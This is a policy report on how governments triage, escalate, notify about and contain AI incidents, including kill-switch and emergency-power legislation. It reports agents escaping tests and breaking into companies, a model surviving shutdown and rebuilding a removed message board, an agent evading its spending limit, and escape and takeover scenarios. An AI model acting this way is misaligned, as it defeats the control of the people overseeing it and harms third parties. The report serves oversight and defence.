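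For each layer, officials estimate D, the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover. D ranges from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). They can't know D at the start, so they use the highest value that fits the first reports and revise it as evidence arrives. If the agent had permission to delete records and nobody has checked the backups, D for the records starts at 1.

Gomez and colleagues also set D to 1 for the technical and social layers whenever nobody can regain control of the system. That seems too strict, because a hospital attacked by criminals running an open-weight model can still restore its records, even though nobody can take the model back from them.

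The reason for starting with the worst case comes from environmental economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when an action may do permanent damage and its effects are uncertain, it is worth something to keep one's options open until better information arrives. A simple calculation shows what this means for triage. Suppose that disconnecting a hospital costs £200,000 in cancelled appointments. If the agent really is there, waiting a day for better evidence would cost £10 million in all, because the hospital would lose records for good. Disconnecting is the cheaper choice if p, the probability that the agent is there, satisfies

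p × £10,000,000 > £200,000, or p > 0.02.

If a hospital's good backups cut the cost of waiting to £400,000, p has to exceed 0.5 to justify disconnecting it. A 10% chance would therefore justify disconnecting the other hospital but not this one.

A worst-case rule would lead officials to escalate almost every unexplained failure, because almost any of them could be the start of something terrible. Officials therefore need some positive evidence before they apply the rule.

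### When AI is only a suspect

In November 2026, a run of technology failures raised the question of AI involvement in public. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, and ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) give these causes:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 or 12 (reports differ) | Microsoft | A server upgrade failed, partly because of a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
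| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Cabling work in Arkansas flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system |
| November 16 | United Airlines | A "technology issue" |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | A technical issue with sign-ins |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | Scheduled maintenance |

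The aviation failure grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was all chance, it was "like the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026).

The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The coincidence is also less surprising than it looks, because once flights had stopped across the country, reporters paid attention to faults they would normally have ignored, such as trouble signing in to a hotel's website. Some organisations were also hurrying to install security patches, which can cause faults themselves. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patches for a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites.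 Researchers had used AI to find the flaw in October.

Whether AI was involved depends on how involvement is defined. There was no sign that an AI agent had attacked anyone, and Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused its outage. But by Clayton's account, AI found the flaw that led to the patch that took down the NSA's network. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, officials ask whether AI was "present in the causal chain", and the NSA's outage arguably qualifies, even though the AI worked well. California's SB 53 uses a stricter test, whether the model "materially contributed". That test is better for triage here, because AI specialists would have been little help in repairing a bad patch.

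When AI's role is uncertain, Gomez and colleagues recommend recording confidence that AI was involved as high, medium or low. Officials would drop a case only if they were reasonably sure that AI played no part. Otherwise, they would keep it open and look for evidence while the rest of the assessment continued. Similarly, countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization before anyone has confirmed the cause.

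Responders can deal with the consequences of a failure before they know its cause. More than 4,000 aircraft landed safely during the grounding on November 13, according to the homeland security secretary's testimony (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). Controllers could land them without knowing why the network had failed. Other staff could save logs, ask frontier developers whether any agents were active, and check whether the failed systems shared software or passwords.

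Officials' statements at this stage should leave room for revision. On November 17, hours after the NSA and Apple outages began, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents completely unrelated. Clayton told Congress the next day that they were separate, "based on what we know today". Clayton's wording was better because most of the evidence came from the affected organisations. Hanson notes in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that they were largely investigating themselves. A week later, news broke that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system. Nobody has connected the breach to the outages, but it was a good reason to re-examine them.

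### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is a condition that requires someone to report or escalate an incident. Legislators and researchers have mainly used or proposed four kinds, and each misses some events and catches others that hardly matter.

| Trigger | An event it would miss | An event it would over-report |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | In January 2026, researchers got into a database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. It held about 1.5 million access tokens, but they disclosed the flaw before much harm followed. | A delivery robot bruises a pedestrian. |
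| Dangerous capability | Software that ranks emergency calls puts stroke cases too low. The model is not capable of anything alarming. | A developer releases the tenth model that can hack weak networks, and nobody misuses it. |
| Breach of a control | State-backed hackers direct Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on infrastructure in several countries. The agent does as they ask. | A purchasing agent splits an order to get round its spending limit, and the bank blocks the payments. |
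| Weakened safety claim | An unreleased research model breaks into another company. Its developer has not yet had to make any claims about it. | An academic finds a small error in one of the tests behind a developer's claim. |

SB 53 mostly uses realised harm as its criterion, and the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA uses the breach of a control. Britain has responded to capability alone. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute judged that a preview of Claude Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, this finding prompted the government to write an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats. The test result justified a warning but would not have justified calling out an emergency team.

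*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers be required to report, within 24 hours, any event that weakens a claim in their "national security case". This case argues, claim by claim and with evidence, that a frontier system poses no unacceptable risk.

Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help a technically skilled person without cyber expertise to attack critical infrastructure. It then discovers that the model is coaching such a person through an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the developer has to report the incident, whether or not the attack cuts power.

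Ortega argues that this is easier to apply under pressure than the OECD's concept of a hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" harm. A night-shift team that learns of a plan to flood a water plant's computers with traffic may not know what could plausibly follow. With a national security case, the developer has already worked out much of this. Nuclear operators already report lost safeguards in this way. In 2024, a Connecticut operator notified the regulator that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming.

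Ortega acknowledges some weak points in the proposal. Developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents. The proposal has no standard for how much evidence "weakens" a claim. It also leaves open-weight models for later work and covers only systems that are already public, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

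One suggested remedy for thin claims is to have the agency review each case and require broad ones, such as "this system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". But deciding whether an event weakens such a claim is about as hard as deciding whether the event could plausibly lead to harm, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve. The method works best with narrow claims, so an agency would have to require a long list of them.

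A government can set different triggers for different responses. A report takes a developer an hour or two, so a weakened safety claim or a broken control is enough to justify one. Waking a minister or cutting off a data centre is far more disruptive and should require evidence of serious harm or growing danger. American nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to notify the regulator, depending on the incident's severity.

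### Severity scales

Cyber agencies use scales that link an incident's severity to who should handle it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has six categories, the top three being "national cyber emergency", "highly significant incident" and "significant incident". Ministers lead the response to a national cyber emergency. POST reports that 204 of the 429 incidents in the NCSC's 2025 review fell into the top three categories, which the NCSC calls "nationally significant". Because that label covers nearly half the caseload, the distinctions within it are more useful for setting priorities.

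The US scale, which Matthews describes in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, also has six levels. White is for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, green for one that is unlikely to have wider consequences, and yellow for one that could have them. Officials rate an incident orange if they expect it to have a measurable effect on national security, public safety or the economy, and red if they expect severe effects. Black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives.

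Officials can use these levels before the damage is complete, because the levels depend largely on what they expect to happen. The levels would work for the hospital agent, which might be rated yellow at the first hospital and orange or red by the tenth. They don't fit the false murder tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia's police, because no computer was compromised. The worst outcome was a wrongful arrest, which a cyber agency has no practice rating.

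Financial regulators use numerical thresholds where they can. Under the EU's rules for banks' computer systems, the tests for a "major" incident include whether it affects more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours, reaches two or more member states, or costs more than €100,000. A duty officer can check these figures at any hour, but would find it much harder to judge whether an incident falls under the AI Act's category of infringing obligations that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on measurable stand-ins for such legal terms.

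### Degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" can describe anything from an agent that ignores a spending limit to human extinction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) tries to separate these. Its researchers reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They arrived at three degrees:

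- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Both the Hugging Face attack and the 20 visa applications would be deviations. The scale is useful for stopping legislators from treating every disobedient agent as a catastrophe or dismissing loss of control as science fiction. It is less useful to a duty officer, because nobody will be triaging a strict loss of control and nearly every incident so far belongs in the mildest category. The scale also has no clear place for an agent that has copied itself to rented servers abroad and done nothing yet. Such an incident is hard to interrupt but not severe, and early escalation would probably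 help most there.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks also differed on how to escalate risks. The researchers warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone noticed, which is a reason to trigger the response well before damage is visible.

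The October 2026 US guidance on control incidents partly closes this gap by setting a threshold for reporting, though that threshold covers the visa applications as well as a runaway agent. The guidance has no severity scale, and Britain's October statement has no threshold for activating a plan. An official who received a report of an escaped agent in December 2026 could use the US cyber scale if the agent had broken into a computer system, but would otherwise have to improvise.

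### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed public proposal for an escalation threshold. It concerns when an incident needs international coordination, but much of it would work inside one country. Officials apply eight criteria in sequence to decide whether to escalate the incident, send other countries an alert, or discard the incident from the international process.

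1. *AI's role.* Officials decide whether AI was a causal factor and how confident they are.
2. *Scope.* Some laws exclude military or national security systems. The proposal excludes none.
3. *Immediate triggers.* Officials escalate at once if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if the weights of a dangerous model have got out and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer lacks a confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system.
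4. *Patterns.* They look for related incidents with the same root cause. The window is about 30 days for shared technology, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. If they find any, they add the harms together.
5. *Severity.* They check whether harm has occurred in a recognised category, such as physical injury, financial loss or privacy, and rate it on a five-level scale. They escalate if any category reaches level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic).
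6. *Spread.* They escalate if there is confirmed harm in two or more countries. They also escalate harm that is still spreading across borders, if containing it needs action abroad or if it is irreversible. If neither applies, they send an alert.
7. *Permanent harm.* They escalate if irreversible damage in one country has consequences for others, even though the incident itself has stopped.
8. *Near misses.* They send an alert if the event could have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

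The Hugging Face attack came three months after the paper, so it is a fair test of the paper's advice. By July 20, OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible. The first difficulty is deciding whether the immediate trigger applied. An official who read the word "confirmed" in the trigger strictly would have escalated. OpenAI ran the models on its own machines and could shut them down, but it had not confirmed that it had stopped them all, and it missed a version that kept running until July 29.

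If the official did not, they would next add the harm at Hugging Face to the harm at the other companies the agents had entered. The total would probably still fall below level 4. The incident would then escalate if any victim was in a second country. If none was, it would probably lead to an alert, because other developers were running similar tests. That alert could have prompted Anthropic's search of its own records even without a public announcement.

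Under the spread criterion, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate an incident, however small the harm. A shopping chatbot that overcharged a few customers in France and Belgium by €5 would trigger escalation, while one that cost customers in a single country millions might not. Requiring a minimum level of severity as well would fix this.

### How the criteria did on real incidents

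Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five escalated, two produced alerts and three ended in a discard.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users make sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
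| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign that uses AI | Escalate |
| Websites linked to that campaign plant propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate |
| Researchers find Moltbook's exposed database | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India disrupt an alleged ricin plot; AI's role is unknown | Discard |
| Israel reportedly uses AI to select military targets | Discard |
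| OpenAI allegedly doesn't warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

The criteria worked well for distinct events with an identifiable AI system and one serious kind of harm, such as the espionage. They did worst on psychological harm and manipulation. The severity scale describes tangible losses, so neither the Grok images nor the chatbot users' distress reached level 4 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the method can't combine them. It also rates harm to a child the same as harm to an adult. Gomez and colleagues call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm.

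Both incidents were still escalated because they crossed borders. The paper is inconsistent about this, since according to another passage, the Grok images met the severity criterion once the assessors had added them together. The inconsistency matters to anyone who wants to use the criteria within one country, because a domestic incident that the severity scale missed would not meet the border test either.

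Ongoing harm poses another problem. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because ChatGPT is available almost everywhere, this harm would always meet the spread criterion and the incident would stay escalated indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean over 200,000 more people a week, and officials could reasonably treat that rise as the incident. Developers would first have to measure the same thing. Currently, OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic counts conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

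Two of the decisions to discard a case seem to conflict with the criteria. The assessors discarded the military case as out of scope, although the scope rule excludes nothing and they estimated the case's severity at the maximum. They discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, although their rule is to keep uncertain cases open. If the people who designed the criteria apply them unevenly even with time to think, duty officers will too. Rehearsing with different assessors would show how often they disagree.

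Missing information limited almost every test. Developers hold the conversation logs and internal safety assessments that officials would need, and no single developer can see a pattern that runs across several companies. Even pooled data would not have revealed the Russian campaign, because it left no signal in any developer's systems, as Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*. Intelligence agencies and journalists found it, so whoever runs the triage also needs to be in contact with them.

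### Early warning after Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of April 28, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a country that has an accident to promptly notify, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any state that the radiation could significantly affect. The country must say what happened, when and where. A companion treaty covers requests for help.

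The International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza, however mild the outbreak looks. Gomez and colleagues modeled their immediate triggers on this list.

No equivalent treaty exists for AI. EU cyber rules provide for cross-border notification when an incident affects two or more member states, and national response teams in many countries already exchange technical warnings. These channels would carry news of an AI agent that broke into a network, but probably not of stolen model weights or a model that had helped somebody design a pathogen.

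An international agreement to notify other countries of AI incidents also needs domestic rules that require developers to report incidents to their own governments. Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout without Soviet help, but a country whose servers an AI agent has entered usually can't identify the agent, so it depends much more on the developer and the developer's government. After the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, a treaty like the one for nuclear accidents could have obliged the United States to warn Australia sooner, but only if OpenAI had told the US government.

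### Agreements drafted in advance

AI security institutes are one possible channel. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members that included the US, the UK, Japan and the EU but not China. The members have worked together on research and testing. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should give the institutes formal roles in a crisis, along with the money and authority those roles require. Staff at the institutes already know each other, but a developer may share less with an institute that might pass its secrets to nine other governments.

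Wilkinson and colleagues expect no binding global agreement on frontier AI until a crisis makes the consequences of inaction too serious to ignore, so they want governments to have draft agreements ready beforehand. The drafts would set out the scope and main obligations, and would be modular so that governments could use only the parts that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce them. The drafts would also define "red lines", such as AI help with designing biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger agreed procedures.

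The main precedent offered for drafting agreements early is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a family of powerful greenhouse gases. American-led drafters had a full text ready years before a deal was politically possible, so the final agreement came relatively quickly. The example supports this approach, but it involved a gradual phase-down rather than an emergency, so it doesn't show that governments would use a draft during a crisis.

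The case studies are more cautionary. The 2008 financial crisis produced lasting rules because it hurt all the major powers, governments had existing institutions to build on, and experts broadly agreed about what had gone wrong. COVID-19 was just as urgent but produced few lasting international rules or institutions, partly because governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines. An AI incident in which one country's company harms another country looks more like COVID-19 in this respect, because there is someone to blame.

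### Secrecy and rivalry

The United States and China have the most advanced models and are the least willing to limit them jointly. Wilkinson and colleagues write that Washington sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and that Beijing can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. Allies don't always share access to models either. The Trump administration, for example, temporarily blocked foreign testers.

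These objections apply more to inspections than to warnings. One government can tell another that an AI agent has entered a power company's network, and share the time and the internet addresses involved, without revealing anything about the model's weights. A narrow agreement on notification therefore has a better chance than a broad one on what developers may build.

Rival governments also have reason to want a way to talk during an incident. Suppose an American company's agent breaks out of a test and enters a Chinese electricity network. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States into critical infrastructure, which could look like the start of a military attack. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency back-channels like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. An American official could use one to explain that nobody had ordered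 the intrusion. Chinese officials might not believe this, but they would be more likely to if the call came before their engineers found the agent and included enough detail to help remove it.

That detail may be the hardest to share. If the agent got in through a software flaw that nobody has patched, describing the flaw to a rival gives the rival a way into every other network that has it. An agreement could let the warning country withhold the description for a few days while the software's maker prepares a patch, provided that the country sends the addresses and the time of entry at once.

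## Stopping an incident and the emergency powers it needs

In July 2026, OpenAI could turn off its own agents and Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials without anyone's permission. A government needs emergency powers when the company that controls the system refuses to act, doesn't answer the phone or won't accept that its system is responsible.

Containment stops an incident from spreading or continuing. It doesn't explain the cause or repair the damage. A careless shutdown can also cause new damage.

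### Four places to stop an agent

An AI agent usually depends on several organisations. A developer runs the model, someone has an account to use it, and a data centre supplies the machines. To do harm, the agent also needs the target's computers to keep accepting its traffic. Responders can step in at any of these points. The times in the table are rough and assume that responders know where to look.

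| Where | Who holds the switch | How fast it works | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's service | The developer | Minutes for one service; days if staff have to hunt for every copy | Every customer of that model, perhaps including hospitals and banks |
| A user's account | The developer, or the company that sold the access | Minutes | That customer's other work |
| The cloud provider or data centre | The provider or the building's operator | Minutes for one customer's machines; longer for a whole site | Little if the provider can isolate one customer, otherwise every business on the site |
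| The affected infrastructure | The hospital, bank or utility | Minutes to disconnect, days or weeks to reconnect safely | The service that people depend on |

Closing an account does the least collateral damage, so it is usually worth trying first. But a criminal can open another account, and some agents are not run by a customer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were OpenAI's own, so only OpenAI could turn them off at the source.

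A cloud provider knows which customer rents which machine, though it may know little about what the customer's software is doing. It can often disconnect a machine from the network while leaving it running. That is better than cutting the power, which erases the machine's working memory and any evidence in it.

A hospital under attack can always disconnect its own network without anyone's cooperation. This protects the hospital, but it then has to treat patients without its records, and the agent can still attack other hospitals.

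The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that use AI agents to maintain an emergency shutdown capability so that they can quickly "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. It also recommends measures that trace each action to a particular system or user. Without them, a hospital that runs six agents would have to stop all six if one misbehaved, because it couldn't tell which one was responsible.

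### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The parameters of a hosted model stay on the developer's machines, and customers send requests to those machines. Users choose where to run an open-weight model, and their copies need no connection to the developer, so the developer cannot stop them by closing an account or sending an instruction. It can remove the file from its website and publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep it, share it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

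In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted a link to the parameters on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the model continued to circulate.

The other stopping points still work to some extent. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, which most users rent, so a cloud provider can cut off a customer who is using such a model in an attack. But a small model may run on a laptop, and then the police have to find the laptop while others protect likely targets by fixing the flaws the attacker is using.

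### When regaining control is costly and when it is impossible

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies the worst incidents by how hard it would be to regain control. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either "extremely costly" or impossible.

If regaining control is extremely difficult, a government needs plans to contain the system, eliminate the threat and recover. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, so only work done beforehand is useful. To keep regaining control possible, even if difficult, Gruetzemacher suggests relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a very capable system couldn't get around by persuasion or hacking. For example, autonomous machines might need cryptographic authorisation built into their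 hardware, and people might keep hand-operated controls for shutting down energy systems quickly.

The paper further divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, where an AI system deliberately works against human control, and accidental ones, where people lose control for other reasons. For example, many agents may react to each other faster than people can follow. The table gives the proposed responses at three levels of severity.

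| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person has to approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools to counter the threat |
| Class 1: major restrictions | Regulators order emergency shutdowns and split up national networks | Governments cut off networks and computing power, and coordinate abroad |
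| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Several countries shut systems down together | Governments turn off power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse |

The measures in the accidental column are circuit-breakers, like the automatic halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast. A circuit-breaker acts without waiting for a decision, gives people time to investigate, and is easy to reset. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate escalation, in which more senior people authorise each step and nobody relaxes it until they have verified the threat is gone. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies elsewhere, so restoring the network too soon could restart the incident.

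Separating containment from elimination is useful even for much smaller incidents. For example, OpenAI removed its agents' message board but left a model running, and that model rebuilt the board.

The split between accidental and adversarial cases is harder to use because responders seldom know in the first hours why an agent is misbehaving. A circuit-breaker has an advantage here because responders can use it without knowing the cause. The classes also don't fit the paper's definition well, since Class 0 includes events that a developer can trivially stop, which are not "extremely costly" to bring under control. No real incident has tested the upper two classes, and the attack on Hugging Face would belong in Class 0 at most.

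One of the paper's scenarios describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on identifiable machines because it hasn't yet spread to others. A government that has to draft a law granting emergency powers during that period will probably miss the chance to stop the system.

### What existing law allows

Emergency powers come in three kinds, and governments already have some of each.

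| Power | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Regulators can demand it from essential services and cloud providers under the 2018 network security regulations | Prosecutors can use subpoenas and search warrants | The Commission can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models |
| Direct a company | Ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | CISA's emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies | The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk |
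| Restrict or shut down a system | Emergency regulations; ministers can also have Ofcom, the communications regulator, suspend a telecoms service | Export controls, court orders, and presidential powers over communications in wartime | The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The Civil Contingencies Act is the broadest of these laws. It applies when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to health services. If the need is urgent and existing law isn't enough, ministers can make regulations with almost the same reach as an Act of Parliament. Ministers could probably use them to order a British data centre to disconnect a customer. But the government didn't use these powers even during COVID-19, and nobody has publicly drafted and rehearsed regulations for an AI incident.

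American powers are more scattered. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Courts have also allowed the government to act on private computers. In April 2021, the FBI obtained a warrant to remove hackers' software from hundreds of email servers whose owners had not cleaned them. A similar warrant might let investigators remove copies of a rogue agent, if they could find them.

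The US government can move quickly without a special law, as it reportedly did with its 90-minute demand to Anthropic over the Fable model. Anthropic complied, but if it had fought the demand, officials would have faced the question of what they could legally compel it to do.

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest power over models themselves, and the Commission can enforce it with fines. But the Act is basically a product-safety law, and its procedures suit a faulty product better than an agent that is spreading between hospitals. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requires any measures, and national authorities can give a company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw a dangerous AI system. A recall order also would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

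### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's three powers

In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre wanted a future AI bill to let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct what the companies do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. These powers work best in that order, because officials who don't know which customer is running an agent can't direct a developer to close the right account, and may block a model for the whole country instead.

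Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the Centre's report, told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours might pull levers in laws 20 or 50 years old and find them "not really attached to anything". The Civil Contingencies Act, then 21 years old, is as broad as the Centre wants, but it has no list of people to call at AI companies, sets no technical standard for cutting off a model, and doesn't require anyone to practise.

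The report's 34 proposals avoid controls on how companies build their models, which makes them easier for a country like Britain to adopt, since it doesn't have to regulate American companies' research. It also means relying on a response after a dangerous model is already in use. Shaffer Shane said the approach accepted that dangerous models would be more widely available than anyone would ideally want.

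The Centre's recommendations need more detail to work as law. "During a crisis" reasonably describes when to use the powers, but a company that receives an order would want to know who declared the crisis and how to challenge the order.

### Amendment NC12

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, attempted such detail in 2026 with *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), which proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers". Eleven other MPs, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, supported it, as did ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. The table compares the amendment with Britain's existing emergency law.

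| | Civil Contingencies Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An urgent threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, security | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a network compromise that poses a "catastrophic risk" |
| Decision-maker | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | The Secretary of State |
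| What they can order | Almost anything Parliament could enact | The shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it deploys |
| Parliament's role | Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve | A report within seven days, then a debate in each House if ministers can arrange one |
| Time limit | 30 days, though ministers can make new regulations | None in the clause |
| Appeal | Judicial review | The High Court for some enforcement action; otherwise judicial review |
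| Status | In force | Not adopted |

A "catastrophic risk" means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The disruption need not have happened yet, but some network must already be compromised, so a worrying test result would not be enough.

NC12's most practical provisions concern preparation. Data centres that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming work. Failing to meet these requirements would be an offence.

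The clause has gaps that its supporters may not have intended. It covers AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to essential services. A developer's unreleased research model usually isn't available to either, so the clause might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if the model were running in Britain. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that the power would help if somebody were developing a dangerous superintelligence on British soil. As drafted, the power would help only after that system had become available to users and contributed to a compromise.

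The right to apply to the High Court is also limited to enforcement action, such as closing premises after an operator has failed to install the required equipment. A data centre challenging the shutdown order itself would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, unless the regulations added an appeal. The court could order compensation in the enforcement cases, which matters to a business whose customers have just lost their service.

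NC12 would only have allowed regulations to create the powers, so ministers could not have used them immediately even if Parliament had passed it.

### What the UK government did instead

The Commons debated NC12 along with many other amendments on June 16, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all, but did not vote on NC12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill then went to the House of Lords without NC12.

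Before September, peers revived the idea of a kill switch, calling it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). On September 4, Howse reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. A week later, the Cabinet Office rejected a kill switch and told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The government's two positions are compatible if it wants the power to block a model without promising to switch it off, but officials did not explain the difference.

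On October 19, the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers presented it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from happening again, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. The critic Elle Smith describes broad powers to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for refusal (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). On either description, the amendment would mainly let the government obtain information and direct companies, which comes closer to meeting the first two of the Centre's three requests than the third.

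The bill also gives ministers a general power to issue directions in the interests of national security. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the government proposed in August to redraft the provision to cover "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". Large data centres will come under the bill, with Ofcom as the proposed regulator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Even without NC12, ministers could therefore arguably order a large data centre to disconnect a dangerous AI system. They would still lack NC12's requirements for equipment and practice, which would make an order work quickly.

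### Proposals in Congress

California's SB 53 relies on transparency and fines, and gives no official the power to turn off a model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was vetoed, would have required developers, before training a model, to have the means to carry out a "full shutdown". This requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control, and not the others, which nobody could recall. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

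By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and have it evaluate models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference | Status |
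|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

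Approval before release is a good safeguard against a dangerous product, but it would not have prevented the main incidents of 2026, which happened during tests. The SAFE AI draft comes closer to addressing this problem, because an evaluator inside the company might see a test going wrong. The evaluator would still need the authority to stop the test, or at least a way to contact someone who has it.

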